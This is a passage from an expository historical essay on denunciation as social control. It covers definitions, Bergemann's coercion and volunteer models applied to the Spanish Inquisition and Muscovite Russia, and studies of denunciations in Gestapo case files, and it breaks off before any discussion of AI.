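# Surveillance and peer denunciation as means of social control, from the Inquisition to AI

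## How a report becomes a punishment

Denunciation means reporting someone's alleged wrongdoing to an authority or a public that can punish it. Inquisitors in fifteenth-century Spain gathered denunciations of heretics, the Nazi secret police received them by the thousand, and police forces and benefit offices in today's democracies take similar reports by telephone and web form. Historians treated the subject as marginal until the 1980s, when researchers began to work through the case files of the Nazi police, and later through the archives that opened after the fall of communism in Eastern Europe.

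Surveillance is the systematic collection of information about people in order to influence or control them. A caretaker who writes down the names of a tenant's visitors every evening for the police is conducting surveillance, but a neighbour who happens to notice the visitors is not. The caretaker is also an informant, meaning a person who reports repeatedly to an authority, usually after that authority has recruited him. The historian Timothy Garton Ash, in *Comparative Horrors* (1998), notes that the related word "informer" generally implies a regular, paid relationship with the police. Democracies also use informants. The UK government (2022) counts them, alongside undercover officers, among its "covert human intelligence sources" and uses these sources against terrorism, drug dealing and child abuse. Both denouncers and informants can bring about a sanction, which is a penalty that may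 be formal (an arrest, a fine) or social (dismissal, shunning, harassment).

### What makes a report a denunciation

Garton Ash had written that Dr Warmbier, a lecturer in Marxism-Leninism at Leipzig University, "denounced" a friend in the 1950s. A theatre director who knew Warmbier wrote to object to the word. He argued that Warmbier's letter had not decisively contributed to the friend's dismissal from the university, that it had not gone to an official body, and that Warmbier, a sincere Communist, had no selfish reason for writing it. The director was in effect proposing three tests for denunciation, based on consequence, addressee and motive, and each has problems.

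Motive is the weakest of these criteria. The French revolutionaries coined *dénonciation* for the selfless unmasking of public enemies, and kept the older word *délation* for self-interested sneaking to a tyrant. Other languages have similar pairs. The historian Sheila Fitzpatrick, in *A Little Swine* (2005), points out that Americans admire whistleblowers and despise squealers, and that the choice of word depends largely on who is telling and to whom. Fitzpatrick and her fellow historian Robert Gellately used a definition that covers accusations sent to the state or to another authority, such as a church. That leaves out the person who publishes a stranger's name so that a crowd will punish him, so the definition at the head of this section also covers accusations made to a public. Consequence matters in a weaker sense than the director supposed. A report that nobody acts on is still a denunciation,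 provided the recipient had the power to act. Dörner (2001), in *NS-Herrschaft und Denunziation*, makes the point for Nazi Germany, where a neighbour's tale about a careless remark became politically significant only because of what the regime did with it.

Fitzpatrick and Gellately also required a denunciation to be spontaneous, which would exclude the many that were made under obligation or pressure. Landwehr (2005), in the encyclopedia entry *Denunziation*, records that large parts of Europe before 1800 obliged people to report wrongdoing, a duty known in Germany as the *Rügepflicht*. Janssens (2020), in *'It's Not Gossip, It's True'*, studied letters to the Guatemalan police from 1970 to 1985 and found that for some of the writers, denouncing was a way to survive a civil war that left them few choices.

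### Crime reports and whistle-blowing

Read literally, the definition also covers a burglary victim's call to the police, which historians usually want to treat separately. In Landwehr's account, someone who files an ordinary crime report has personally suffered from the offence, while a denouncer typically appeals to the common good and to some shared idea of religious, political or legal order. The sociologist Patrick Bergemann focuses on the offence instead. In *Denunciation and Social Control* (2017), he observes that people in repressive settings mostly denounce political or victimless crimes, meaning remarks and acts that show disagreement with the doctrine of state or church.

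The line between reporting a crime and denouncing someone is unclear. A passer-by who reports a burglar she saw climbing out of a window has lost nothing herself, yet few people would call her a denouncer. *Murder, Denunciation and Criminal Policing in Weimar Berlin*, a historical study, nevertheless applies the word to murder cases. Some writers have tried to settle the matter by looking at the government that receives the report. Fitzpatrick discusses the philosopher Judith Shklar, who held that informing was immoral under the Nazi and Soviet regimes but both moral and necessary in democracies with a decent legal system. Fitzpatrick objects that this would make reporting a serial murderer a civic virtue in West Germany, dubious in East Germany and wrong under Hitler, even though bad states also protect people from murderers.

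Gellately, whom Fitzpatrick quotes, looks instead at what happens after a report is made. An American whose neighbour maliciously reports him as a drug dealer still has a lawyer and a trial. Fitzpatrick thought this reasonable when he said it in 1999 but doubtful by 2005, when the United States and Britain had cut back those protections for terrorism suspects. Her objection does little to weaken his test, though. It shows that a country's safeguards can change within a few years, and that we learn more from how an authority handles a report than from what we call the person who made it.

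*Whistleblowing academic research* (Arroyo and Smaili, 2024) describes whistle-blowers as people who sound the alarm after witnessing an illegal act in their own organisation. Landwehr analyses denunciation as a triangle of denouncer, authority and denounced. Whistle-blowing has a fourth party, the organisation, according to the management scholars Near and Miceli, whom *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* cites. The organisation may employ the whistle-blower, and it is often the first to hear the complaint. Denunciation and whistle-blowing differ but overlap. Soviet citizens wrote in large numbers to higher authorities about bosses who embezzled, bullied or took bribes, and Fitzpatrick classes these letters as both. They were a weapon of the weak, and a risky one, since the higher office might send the letter to the people it accused. *How Social Influence Affects Reporting*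 (2024), a review article by Bergemann, treats crime reporting, whistle-blowing and denunciation together, and he prefers the word "reporting" because it is neutral about the act.

### From observation to punishment

Suppose a town bans garden watering during a drought and opens a tip line. Late one evening, Anna sees a man with a hose behind number 14. She rings the line and names the householder, Mr Bell. A clerk logs the call, an inspector visits, Bell pays a fine, and the neighbours who hear about it put their hoses away.

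For that to happen, someone had to observe an act, work out who did it and report it. The authority then had to triage the report, check it and impose a penalty. Finally, other people had to adjust their behaviour. Any of these steps can fail. The process may stop, so that an offender goes free, or continue with a mistake, so that someone is punished for something he did not do.

Anna may have misread what she saw if the water came from a rain barrel, which the ban allows. She may also be right about the offence but blame Bell when it was his lodger who held the hose. Or she may talk herself out of reporting it. Bergemann, in an interview with Knowable Magazine, says a person must first realise that something reportable has happened and then decide whether to report it. Other people influence both stages. If nobody else on the street seems bothered, Anna may conclude that nothing is wrong.

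Then she has to telephone, and people often do not, partly out of loyalty. *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, by Bergemann and Aven, examined a 2010 survey of US federal employees, in which nearly 3,000 of about 40,000 respondents knew of wrongdoing by a colleague. The more cohesive a work group was, the less likely its members were to report one of their own, and the more likely they were to report an outsider. So Anna may keep quiet about Bell if he belongs to her circle and ring at once if he has just moved in. She may also report him without having seen a hose, because of an old quarrel about a hedge.

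The clerk's part requires judgment. *Understanding Police Enforcement* (Neusteter, O'Toole and colleagues, 2020) traces what happens to a call to 911, the American emergency number. A call-taker questions the caller, picks a category and types a summary. A dispatcher reads this, sometimes changes the category or the priority, and sends officers according to what the screen shows and who is free. The officer therefore arrives with an account that has already passed through two people. In the two police departments they studied most closely, Neusteter and colleagues judged that as many as half of the records might be of limited reliability, because the category was vague or the summary left things out.

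If the inspector finds a dry lawn, he can close the case, and Bell has only had an awkward quarter of an hour because of Anna's error. If the town fines people on the strength of a call alone, Bell is fined for her mistake. Bergemann thinks false reporting takes hold when authorities start punishing the accused with little investigation. Strong due process also often brings penalties for false accusers. Fitzpatrick mentions that prosecutors charged a Chicago man who admitted inventing a story that his relatives had links to Osama bin Laden.

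The town doesn't control how the neighbours adjust, either. Some will obey the ban, some will water secretly at night, and some will stop using their legal rain barrels for fear of being mistaken for violators. A few may realise that they can easily get a man they dislike into trouble by reporting him.

### Why authorities depend on reports

Authorities put up with all this because they have few other ways of finding out what people do. Bergemann attributes this to their lack of local knowledge. An official cannot know which family eats meat in Lent or who told the joke about the leader, but the neighbours can. A victim of theft usually has a reason to come forward, but an offence without a victim goes undetected unless an official happens to be present or somebody who was not harmed reports it. Repressive governments forbid more of these offences, so they need more help from the public than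 tolerant ones do. Gellately's *Denunciation as a subject of historical research* (2001) reaches the same conclusion about authoritarian regimes generally.

Ordinary policing also depends on reports from the public. Bergemann cites studies from 1970 to 1980 in which citizens prompted more than 70, 80 and even 90 per cent of the occasions on which police turned out. According to the Knowable interview, tips from witnesses, victims and whistle-blowers lead to 95 per cent of police investigations into crimes.

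Newer records are more mixed. Neusteter and colleagues found that 911 calls made up most of the entries in the dispatch systems of Tucson and New Orleans, while in Camden, New Jersey, and in Seattle officers themselves started most of the recorded events. Detroit switched from one pattern to the other during the study period. They warn that the contrast between Camden and Tucson may partly reflect how the two departments keep records. Dispatch systems also log all kinds of police activity, including traffic stops, which require no tip. The older finding probably holds best for offences that happen indoors or between people who know each other, the offences that matter most in the history of denunciation.

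### Scale, cost, anonymity and incentives

Systems of denunciation differ in how many people they involve. In 2002 the US government proposed a scheme called TIPS, under which millions of lorry drivers, postal workers, meter readers and others would have reported suspicious activity they saw on the job. It dropped the plan after widespread objections. The number of reports also matters, because someone has to sort them. Americans make at least 240 million calls to 911 each year.

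Each step between a report and a punishment takes time and money and carries risk. Fitzpatrick remarked in 2005 that the web had made it easier than ever to denounce, with online forms at the FBI and the British benefits ministry. An online form saves the accuser a walk to the police station, but it doesn't shorten the investigation or much reduce the trouble for the accused. When reporting gets easier, the strain therefore tends to shift to triage.

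Either the accuser or the target can be anonymous, with very different effects. Landwehr traces the accuser's anonymity to the inquisitorial procedure of Pope Innocent III, under which a church court could open a case without a formal accuser and on an unsigned report. This protects honest witnesses from revenge, but it also makes liars hard to punish. The target is ordinarily anonymous in a crowd or behind a pseudonym on a web forum. Until someone identifies the target, the chain cannot get past its second link, however many people saw what happened.

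Incentives are what the accuser stands to gain or avoid. The Roman Empire and Restoration England paid for denunciations, and Muscovite Russia punished people who failed to make them. American *qui tam* laws give people who report fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers. Often the authority offers nothing and the accuser has a private reason, such as wanting to ruin a rival. Bergemann calls systems that use threats or rewards the coercion model and those that simply wait for reports the volunteer model.

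### Precision, recall and base rate

Suppose 20 of the drought town's 1,000 householders water illegally. The base rate, or how common something is in the whole population, is then 2 per cent. Callers name 25 householders, of whom 10 broke the ban. Precision, the share of flagged people who were flagged correctly, is 10 out of 25, or 40 per cent. Recall, the share of the people being looked for who are found, is 10 out of 20, or 50 per cent.

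Now the town starts paying for tips. Callers name 60 householders, including 15 of the 20 offenders. Recall rises to 75 per cent and precision falls to 25 per cent. The town catches five more offenders, but the number of innocent people the inspector visits rises from 15 to 45. An official who looked only at recall would call this a success. This trade-off tends to get worse as the offence gets rarer, because there are more innocent people to name by mistake for each offender.

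An authority can estimate precision if it checks its reports carefully and records the results. Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on offences that nobody reported. For violent crime in the United States, a national survey helps by asking people what has happened to them, whether or not the police heard of it. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* (2025), police learned of almost half of all violent victimisations, ranging from 73 per cent of robberies to 24 per cent of rapes and sexual assaults. Criminologists call unreported offences the dark figure of crime, and *The Mobilization of Criminal Law* (2017) concludes that most offences go unreported.

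No one ran such a survey in the dictatorships. The archives preserve reported cases, and Dörner warns that historians who spend years with those files can come to believe that nearly everyone was a denouncer. He argues that most people in Nazi Germany who heard a punishable remark never reported it.

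## Threats, rewards and grudges in Spain and Russia, 1486 to 1649

Archives of denunciations record who accused whom, and of what, but not who kept silent. Bergemann's 2017 study used two collections of complaints, one from the early Spanish Inquisition and one from the first decades of Romanov Russia. In each, he compared the targets of accusers who had something to gain or fear from the authorities with the targets of accusers who did not.

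Bergemann wanted to know why people help governments that repress them. One common answer is that people absorb the regime's ideology and report those who don't share it. Another is hostility between ethnic or religious groups. Bergemann doubts that either explains most denunciations, because authorities that checked the reports they received found many to be false, and because people so often denounce members of their own group. The first reason is weaker, since a sincere believer can be wrong about a neighbour. Still, historians who have worked through particular archives have mostly concluded that denouncers acted out of self-interest, and Bergemann adds a distinction between two forms of it.

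### Two models and six predictions

In the coercion model, officials use threats or rewards to get denunciations. The threat can be implicit, as when people believe that denouncers are safer from suspicion than neighbours who stay silent. People then think mainly about what will satisfy the official. In the volunteer model, officials are just as eager for reports but use neither threats nor rewards, so people think about their own village instead. Every community has some lasting dislikes, which sociologists call negative ties, and an official who investigates any complaint gives people a way to harm a rival without confronting him. Bergemann presents both models as ideal types, deliberate simplifications that real cases only approximate, and he expects some cases to mix the two.

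He derives six predictions from them. Volunteers should live closer to the people they accuse, because harming someone in a distant town does not raise their own standing at home. They should also know them better, because grudges need regular contact to last. The two should be of similar rank, because a weaver who wants more customers has to harm another weaver, and people quarrel most easily when they cannot agree which of them ranks higher.

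People under pressure from an official have no such reason to prefer a neighbour, an acquaintance or an equal, so their targets should be more scattered. They should also name more people than someone with a grudge would, because a longer list is more likely to satisfy the official and most people have few real enemies. And they should favour the kind of offender he is looking for. Under both models, false reports should be common. Someone under pressure who has nothing to tell may invent an offence, or may protect his friends by naming somebody else. Someone with a grudge may not know of any offence by his enemy, and so may invent one.

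### Spain: from the Edict of Grace to the Edict of Faith

The Spanish Inquisition began as a campaign against conversos, the Jews who had converted to Christianity and their descendants. Queen Isabella of Castile and King Ferdinand of Aragon obtained the Pope's permission for a court under their own control, and in 1480 they appointed the first inquisitors to find conversos who secretly kept Jewish practices.

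The inquisitors travelled from village to village. In each one, an inquisitor preached a sermon explaining what counted as an offence and then proclaimed the Edict of Grace. Villagers usually had 30 days to come forward. Those who told him everything they knew would escape trial and burning at the stake and receive a light penance. Martínez Peñas (2015) points out in *Aproximación al estudio de la denuncia o delación* that this mercy applied only to people who confessed their own faults and also handed over the other heretics they knew of.

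Conversos had good reason to fear a trial. Bergemann cites the historian Stephen Haliczer, who found that the tribunal of Valencia convicted 99.4 per cent of the people it tried between 1478 and 1530. The promise of safety for cooperating during the grace period was mostly worthless, since 88 per cent of those who did so in Valencia later stood trial. The inquisitors could use a penitent's confession against him simply by saying that he had held something back.

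Officials typically arrested a denounced person, held him in jail throughout the trial and auctioned his possessions one by one to pay for his keep. They kept the time and place of the alleged offence vague so that he could not work out who had accused him. Martínez Peñas traces this practice to instructions that Inquisitor General Tomás de Torquemada issued in 1484, which barred the court from giving a defendant a full copy of the witness statements. The Inquisition set harsh penalties for false denunciation, but a defendant who did not know who had accused him could hardly show that the accuser had a motive to lie, such as owing him money.

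Even the lightest punishment required the convicted person to wear a yellow smock, the *sanbenito*, in public and to forfeit all property acquired since the offence. It also barred them from certain occupations and from riding a horse. Breaking any of these conditions could bring a new trial, with burning as the automatic sentence.

In 1500 the Edict of Faith replaced the Edict of Grace. On Bergemann's reading, the only change was to the incentives. Inquisitors still urged people to denounce others, but they dropped the promise of protection, which the conversos by then knew was false, and staying silent no longer left people worse off. He therefore treats the years before 1500 as an example of the coercion model and the years from 1500 as an example of the volunteer model.

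### The Soria complaints

His Spanish evidence is 554 complaints that the inquisitors' notaries recorded between 1486 and 1502 in the diocese of Soria and Burgo de Osma, in north-central Spain. He removed 86 that came from Jews, who were not subject to the pressure on conversos, which left 171 from before 1500 and 297 from 1500 onwards. He then read each complaint for details about the two people involved.

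| | Before 1500 | From 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuser and accused lived in the same village | 48% | 63% |
| Median distance between them, if in different villages | 96 km | 30 km |
| Close relationship | 27% | 51% |
| Distant relationship | 56% | 29% |
| Accuser and accused of the same sex | 68% | 80% |
| Accuser named several people | 23% | 13% |
| Accusation concerned Jewish practices | 46% | 27% |
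| Accused was already dead | 25% | 5% |

Every change in the table is in the direction that the two models imply, and statistical tests suggest that chance alone would rarely produce changes this large. Bergemann counted a relationship as close if, for example, the two people did business together, talked directly or had been inside each other's houses. He counted it as distant if the accuser had only overheard the offence or learned of it from someone else. The evidence on rank is weaker, because notaries recorded both people's occupations in only 65 complaints, and the rise in the share of accusations between people of similar standing, from 46 to 55 per cent, is too small to rule out chance. He also used sex as a measure of status, because women ranked below men, but men and women may simply have kept different company.

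The figures for dead people are the most revealing. Inquisitors put the dead on trial, so information about a dead heretic was useful to them. A frightened converso could show he was cooperating by naming a dead uncle, which harmed no living person except perhaps the heirs. Someone with a grudge had no reason to denounce a dead enemy. Six people in the files admitted past enmity with the person they accused, and all six made their accusations after 1500.

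The Soria files contain only first statements and no verdicts, so we can't tell how many of the complaints were false. They also include statements from people who thought the Inquisition was burning the innocent. A man named Diego swore that none of those burned at Aranda was a heretic, and the notaries presumably wrote this down because somebody had reported him for saying it.

### Other explanations for the Spanish shift

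The Edict of Faith may have put more pressure on people than Bergemann supposes. According to Martínez Peñas, the change of 1500 obliged Christians to denounce suspected heretics and stiffened the penalties for failing to do so. He finds signs that people took this obligation seriously. In his sample of 380 defendants before the Inquisition's courts in Spain and its American colonies, about 5 per cent of denunciations came from people who barely knew the accused, such as fellow guests at an inn or passengers on a ship. Apart from cases of bigamy, all of these concerned something said or done in front of other people. He suspects that the accusers feared a bystander would report the matter first and leave them to explain their silence. One Portuguese muleteer reported himself a few hours after remarking that it was no sin for a man to have sex with a woman.

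The sample covers several centuries and many tribunals, so it is weak evidence about Soria in 1501. But if silence was still risky after 1500, the Edict of Faith removed a reward and left a threat in place, and the Soria figures are a comparison between a stronger incentive and a weaker one. They would still support the claim that incentives affect whom people accuse.

In Monsalvo Antón's *Herejía conversa y contestación religiosa a fines de la Edad Media*, a study of the same register, accusations of Jewish practice include giving alms to the synagogue and keeping Jewish festivals, and they fill the most pages in the years 1490 to 1492. Ferdinand and Isabella expelled the Jews in 1492, and after that there were no synagogues to give to, which may explain much of the drop from 46 to 27 per cent. The inquisitors' early visits would also have drawn out a backlog of old stories, many of which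 the villagers had already told by 1500. Some witnesses recalled events of forty or fifty years before, and stories that old tend to involve people who have since died or moved away.

The notaries also did not reliably record whether an accuser was a converso or an Old Christian (someone without Jewish ancestry). Bergemann argues that most must have been conversos, as historians have found for Ciudad Real and Valencia. He adds that Old Christians felt no pressure under the Edict of Grace, so if they had made most of the complaints, the pattern would not have changed in 1500. This second argument assumes that only the edict changed, which the comparison is meant to test. Monsalvo Antón also writes that the inquisitors summoned the witnesses to testify, and a person who answers a summons falls somewhere between the two models.

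Finally, much of the register is missing. Bergemann mentions that it lacks several folios and reasons that this matters only if one type of complaint disappeared more often than others. Monsalvo Antón's list of folio numbers shows that 59 of the 185 are missing, nearly a third. Fifty of these form a single gap somewhere between entries dated August 1491 and December 1500. Most of the losses are therefore close to the change of edict and may have affected one period more than the other. Given these losses, Monsalvo Antón, who counted 338 suspects, decided against a strict statistical treatment. But he trusts the testimony, because witnesses who did not know each other often said the same things about the same person. Shared gossip could also explain this agreement.

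### Russia: the Sovereign's Word and Deed

The Russian evidence avoids several of these problems because it compares two groups of people who lived under the same rules in the same years. Mikhail Romanov became tsar in 1613, at the age of 16, after about 15 years of famine, invasion and rival claimants to the throne. To help secure his position, he extended an institution called the Sovereign's Word and Deed, which had applied only to nobles, to all classes. Anyone who heard treasonable talk (a "Word") or saw a treasonable act (a "Deed") had to report it. If someone merely declared to a local official that he knew of one, the official had to open an inquiry. Nobody had defined the offences precisely, and officials pursued drunken remarks about the tsar as zealously as plots.

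Making such a declaration was dangerous. Officials questioned the accuser as well as the accused and could jail both during the inquiry. A trial generally took up to a month, and prisoners sometimes died from hunger and bad air. Officials could torture either party if they thought he was holding something back, but they rarely tortured an accuser who answered freely. The local administrator then reported to Moscow and waited for a decision. Most cases ended in a beating or a short imprisonment, and a few in death. Bergemann infers that people who denounced others despite these risks must have expected a considerable private benefit.

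He classes free people under this system as volunteers, since nobody rewarded them for speaking. Prisoners had an incentive, because they widely believed that useful information could get them out of jail, especially if it reached someone above the local constable. So did people being arrested or beaten, because shouting that they knew of a Sovereign's Word or Deed stopped the beating and started an investigation. The prisoners were usually disappointed, since officials ignored most demands for an audience with the tsar, but as with the Edict of Grace, the incentive worked because people believed in it.

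Russian prisoners had hoped for this kind of bargain long before the Romanovs. *The Duty to Denounce in Muscovite Russia* (1972) opens with Ivan Iaganov, an informant who wrote from prison in the 1530s to the child ruler Ivan IV and suggested that releasing him would help keep the state secure. He had been put in chains after reporting dangerous talk to Ivan's nobles, as he had done for Ivan's father, and explained, "I could not plug my ears with pitch".

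### Prisoners and free people compared

The historian Mark Lapman collected 453 denunciations from the archives of the Service Chancellery, the department in Moscow that handled most of these cases. Bergemann removed 39 by nobles, who reported as administrators, and three from before Mikhail's reign. That left 234 by free people and 177 by prisoners. He counted as prisoners 48 people who made their denunciations while officials were arresting or beating them.

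Some of the differences between prisoners and free people are large. Among prisoners, 18 per cent accused more than one person, against 3 per cent of free people, and 32 per cent named nobody, against 7 per cent of free people. Ruining an enemy required naming him, but a man who mainly wanted a hearing could withhold the name until later. Of the prisoners, 46 per cent insisted on giving their evidence to the tsar in person, against 6 per cent of free people.

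The results on distance and rank are weaker. Free people accused someone from their own region in 88 per cent of cases and prisoners in 81 per cent, but the regions were so large that this reveals little about whether they were neighbours. In the only 164 cases where the files give both parties' social group, free people accused someone of their own group 45 per cent of the time and prisoners 35 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Bergemann could not properly test his predictions about close relationships because the files rarely describe them. Nor could he properly test those about typical offenders, since Russian officials seemed equally interested in every kind of case.

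Unlike the Spanish records, many of the Russian files include the outcome of the inquiry. Investigators concluded that prisoners had fabricated 74 per cent of their denunciations and free people 28 per cent. By their count, then, at most 26 per cent of prisoners' reports and 72 per cent of free people's were true. Some denouncers admitted to lying and gave a reason, and many of them blamed drink or insanity. Of the other explanations, 65 per cent of those from prisoners were that they had wanted something from the authorities, such as an end to a beating, compared with 18 per cent of those from free people. Spite accounted for 2 per cent of prisoners' explanations and 18 per cent of free people's.

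These figures depend on the judgment of officials who used torture. Bergemann notes that enduring torture without confessing was an important defence for the accused, and a denouncer might withdraw a true report under pressure. Officials may also have been quicker to disbelieve a man already in jail, particularly one who wouldn't name anyone. The true rates could therefore be higher or lower than the recorded ones, and the gap between the two groups may partly reflect which group officials were readier to believe.

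Prisoners may differ from free people in other ways. Bergemann accepts that criminals might lie more readily, but sees no reason why they should choose different kinds of target. But one reason they might is that a man in jail sees guards and cellmates every day and hears little news of his village, so his opportunities to denounce people differ as well as his motives. This matters less for the demands to see the tsar and the refusals to give a name, which are hard to explain except as attempts to bargain. A fire in Moscow in 1626 also destroyed almost all the earlier records, but it burned the files of prisoners and free people alike.

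### The duty to report and the penalty for lying

The Russian government knew that people abused the system of denunciation. In 1645 it looked into a drunken servant's claim that his master had spoken disloyally about the new tsar, Aleksei. According to *The Duty to Denounce in Muscovite Russia*, officials questioned the master and cleared him, and the tsar ordered them to beat the servant for lying.

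Aleksei's law code of 1649, the *Sobornoe Ulozhenie*, turned such responses into general rules. Anyone who deliberately brought a false charge of treason was to suffer the punishment the accused would have faced. Slaves and peasants who accused their masters without evidence were to be beaten mercilessly with the knout, a heavy whip, and then returned to those masters. Another article prescribed the knout for slaves who claimed to know of treason and then admitted that they had been drunk or had wanted to escape a beating. The same excuses appear in Lapman's files.

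Informers under the code may not have been volunteers, because it required people of every rank to report any plot against the tsar that they heard about, and it set the death penalty for anyone who knew and kept quiet. It also promised a reward out of a traitor's property to whoever caught or killed him. The duty to report was older than the code. In 1613, residents of Beloozero, in northern Russia, swore to report evil intentions against the ruler, and not to accuse anyone falsely out of enmity or shield anyone out of friendship.

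Bergemann answers with Lapman's observation that people who had known of an offence and not reported it showed no fear of being thought disloyal. If so, the legal threat had little effect on ordinary people, at least before 1649. This is a reasonable defence of his classification. It also means that one cannot tell which model a system fits by reading its laws, since Russians ignored a real threat and the promise that led Spanish conversos to act was false.

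### Why false reports still frighten people

Both systems received many accusations that were false, or that people at the time thought false. Bergemann argues that the systems still controlled behaviour. Some reports were true and led to punishment. More importantly, people knew that the authorities would act on a report and could not predict who might make one, so they took care to give nobody an excuse to report them.

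This does not necessarily follow. If liars picked their victims at random, good behaviour would not protect anyone from them, but it would still lower the overall risk. Suppose that a villager who watches what he says has a 2 per cent chance of being investigated each year, and one who jokes about the saints has a 10 per cent chance. If false accusations add 5 points to both, the risks rise to 7 and 15 per cent, and joking still adds 8 points. Caution stops helping only when the cautious man is as likely to be investigated as the joker. Bergemann thinks caution does help, because it deprives an enemy of a pretext and may soften the consequences if an accusation comes anyway.

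The breadth of the offences also made denunciation easier. Spanish inquisitors prosecuted curses uttered in anger, and Russian officials investigated insults from drunkards. Where nearly everyone has said something punishable, a person with a grudge often does not need to lie. Russian investigators did not judge most free people's denunciations to be fabricated, even though many of these people were probably pursuing a quarrel.

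Bergemann adds that denouncers strengthened the authorities in other ways. Anyone who brings a complaint to an official accepts his right to judge it, and a large number of complaints looks like popular support. Neighbours also become wary of one another and more dependent on officials. Bergemann expects people to blame the authorities when denunciations are forced and each other when they are voluntary. In the Soria files, Álvaro de Prado complained that more than fifteen hundred people had been burned in Castile, and he blamed false witnesses. His complaint fits this expectation, but it is only one man's view.

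Bergemann concludes from this evidence that social control works best when the authorities leave people free to decide whom to denounce. In *Judge Thy Neighbor*, Bergemann (2019) extended the two models to Nazi Germany, where he again found many petty and false complaints. His evidence supports the claim that incentives change whom people accuse, more firmly for Russia than for Spain, but it does not measure how well either system controlled people. The archives don't record how many Spaniards broke the rules before and after 1500, or how many Russians refrained from insulting the tsar. His argument that control takes fewer resources when people volunteer denunciations relies on comparing the numbers of secret police in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union.

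There are also signs that voluntary reporting could fail. Martínez Peñas writes that the Edict of Faith was not very effective at first, and that the Inquisition responded by limiting the edict's benefits to people who also named accomplices and other heretics, and by extending the edict to offences such as blasphemy and sorcery. Bergemann cites the historian Henry Kamen, who found that in many Christian communities with little internal discord, hardly anyone feared the Inquisition. An authority that relies on grudges probably learns less about such communities.

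## The Gestapo and voluntary reports, 1933 to 1945

The Gestapo, short for *Geheime Staatspolizei* (secret state police), was the political police of Nazi Germany. It kept files on the people it investigated, and in some cities thousands of these files survived the war. They are a richer source than the complaints from Soria because many of them follow a case from the first report to the final decision. Historians who read large numbers of them found that many cases began with a report from a neighbour, a relative or a colleague. They still disagree about how much this reveals about German society.

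### The picture of an all-seeing police

In August 1933 a newspaper in Kiel reported that the Gestapo saw, heard and knew everything, when the local branch had about 25 officers. Mallmann, in *Social Penetration and Police Action* (1997), treats the article as an early example of a propaganda image that outlived the regime. After 1945, he argues, the image suited Germans because, if the police had been all-powerful, they did not have to explain why they had gone along with the regime. Historians then repeated it because they studied the leaders' plans for the police more closely than the officers' daily work.

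In *¿Miedo a la Gestapo?*, Frei (1996) thinks Mallmann and his co-author Gerhard Paul exaggerated the myth they wanted to demolish. Eugen Kogon's early book on the SS state, one of their examples, has only half a page on the Gestapo. But Frei accepts that the research of the 1960s dealt mainly with institutions, especially how the SS leader Heinrich Himmler brought the regional political police forces under his control, and neglected everyday practice.

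The Gestapo probably had too few officers to watch everyone. In Prussia in 1935 it had one officer for every 25,000 people, and in Saxony, which was more urban, one for about 10,500. Twenty-two officials in Würzburg covered all of Lower Franconia, which had more than 840,000 inhabitants, according to a history book quoted in the Far Outliers blog post *denunciations aid understaffed police* (2009). Krefeld, with about 170,000 people, had between 12 and 14 officials. The force had grown to 31,374 by January 1944, but by then its officers were working across most of occupied Europe.

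### Where the cases came from

Mann (1979), in *Politische Penetration und gesellschaftliche Reaktion*, was one of the first to count how cases began. About 70 per cent of the Düsseldorf Gestapo's personal files survive, and he sampled 825 of them. Reports from the public had started 213 of these cases, or 26 per cent, more than any other source. Other police and security bodies supplied 17 per cent, the Gestapo's own observations and its informants 15 per cent, and statements made under interrogation 13 per cent. Public offices, Nazi organisations and companies together accounted for 16 per cent. No source is recorded for the remaining 13 per cent.

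Mann thought that the true share of public reports was at least a third. Many files open with a stock phrase meaning that something had come to the office's notice, and he had to count these as the Gestapo's own observations. A report from a party office had probably also begun with a neighbour's remark. People could denounce someone simply by talking to the man who collected for the Nazi welfare organisation, who would pass the story to his superior. About half of the 213 denouncers reported orally, and only seven are recorded as anonymous.

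The historian Robert Gellately did most to bring such findings to wide attention. His 1990 book used the Würzburg archive, which holds about 19,000 files. Files for surnames beginning with A to G and V are missing, according to the catalogue of the USHMM, the Holocaust museum in Washington. This should make little difference to the share of cases that began with a denunciation, since a person's initial is unrelated to how their case began. Gellately concentrated on the regime's racial policies, especially towards Jews and Polish workers. A 1935 law prohibited "race defilement", meaning sexual relations between Jews and non-Jewish Germans. Of the 84 such cases that the Würzburg Gestapo investigated, 45 began with a denunciation.

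A University of Oregon page summarises Gellately's later samples on Polish workers, drawn from the Palatinate, Lower Franconia and the Rhine-Ruhr area. In nearly all of them, voluntary denunciations were the largest source of information on forbidden friendships between Germans and Poles. The Gestapo's own observation was not among the sources.

Other studies give very different shares.

| Place | Cases counted | Share begun by public reports |
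|---|---|---|
| Düsseldorf (Mann) | Sample of files of every kind | 26% |
| Würzburg (Gellately) | Race defilement | 54% |
| Würzburg (Gellately) | Friendship with Jews | 59% |
| Four regions, as summarised by Mallmann | Hostile remarks, race defilement, contact with foreigners, listening to foreign radio | 55–80% |
| Würzburg and Saarbrücken, according to Frei | All arrests | 80% |
| Cologne, according to Frei | Everyone registered in the files | 15% at most |

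Frei took the Cologne figure from a newspaper, so it deserves the least weight. The remaining differences come largely from what each historian counted. The Gestapo could catch someone who cursed Hitler in his kitchen only if a person who heard him talked. Communist cells hid from their neighbours, and Mallmann points out that members of the public could hardly ever expose one. Denunciations therefore make up a low share of cases in an archive with many communists and a high share in a selection of cases about remarks and love affairs.

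The timing of denunciations is also uncertain. In Düsseldorf their number rose from 1939, peaked in 1941 and then fell quickly, while Mallmann's summary of other regions puts the peak in 1943 and 1944. Mann warns that Düsseldorf had lost nearly half its people by 1944, so the fall in reports need not mean people had become less willing to make them.

### Quarrels, advantage and conviction

Mann sorted the 213 Düsseldorf denunciations by motive. He classed 80 (37 per cent) as attempts to settle a private conflict and 50 (24 per cent) as acts of loyalty to the regime. He could not assign a motive to the other 83. The private conflicts included 28 disputes between people living in the same building, 15 family rows, 13 matters of business or money and five quarrels at work.

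These figures are only weak evidence that private motives predominated, though historians often cite them as proof. The private share would be 77 per cent if every unexplained case had been a private quarrel, but the political share would be 62 per cent if all of them had come from convinced Nazis.

Even in cases that seem clear, historians will also overestimate Nazi conviction if they trust the denouncers' letters, and personal grudges if they trust the defendants. Weyland (2026), in *Dangerous Outsiders to the Volksgemeinschaft?*, studied 166 wartime cases from the western Ruhr in which someone had accused a German citizen of Polish descent of sympathy with Poland. Denouncers knew that officers distrusted personal quarrels, so they wrote as patriots. One woman in Duisburg began her 1941 letter by introducing herself as a truly German woman. The accused had just as good a reason to blame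 spite. One porter told the Gestapo that a colleague had denounced him because he had caught the colleague asleep during an air-raid alarm.

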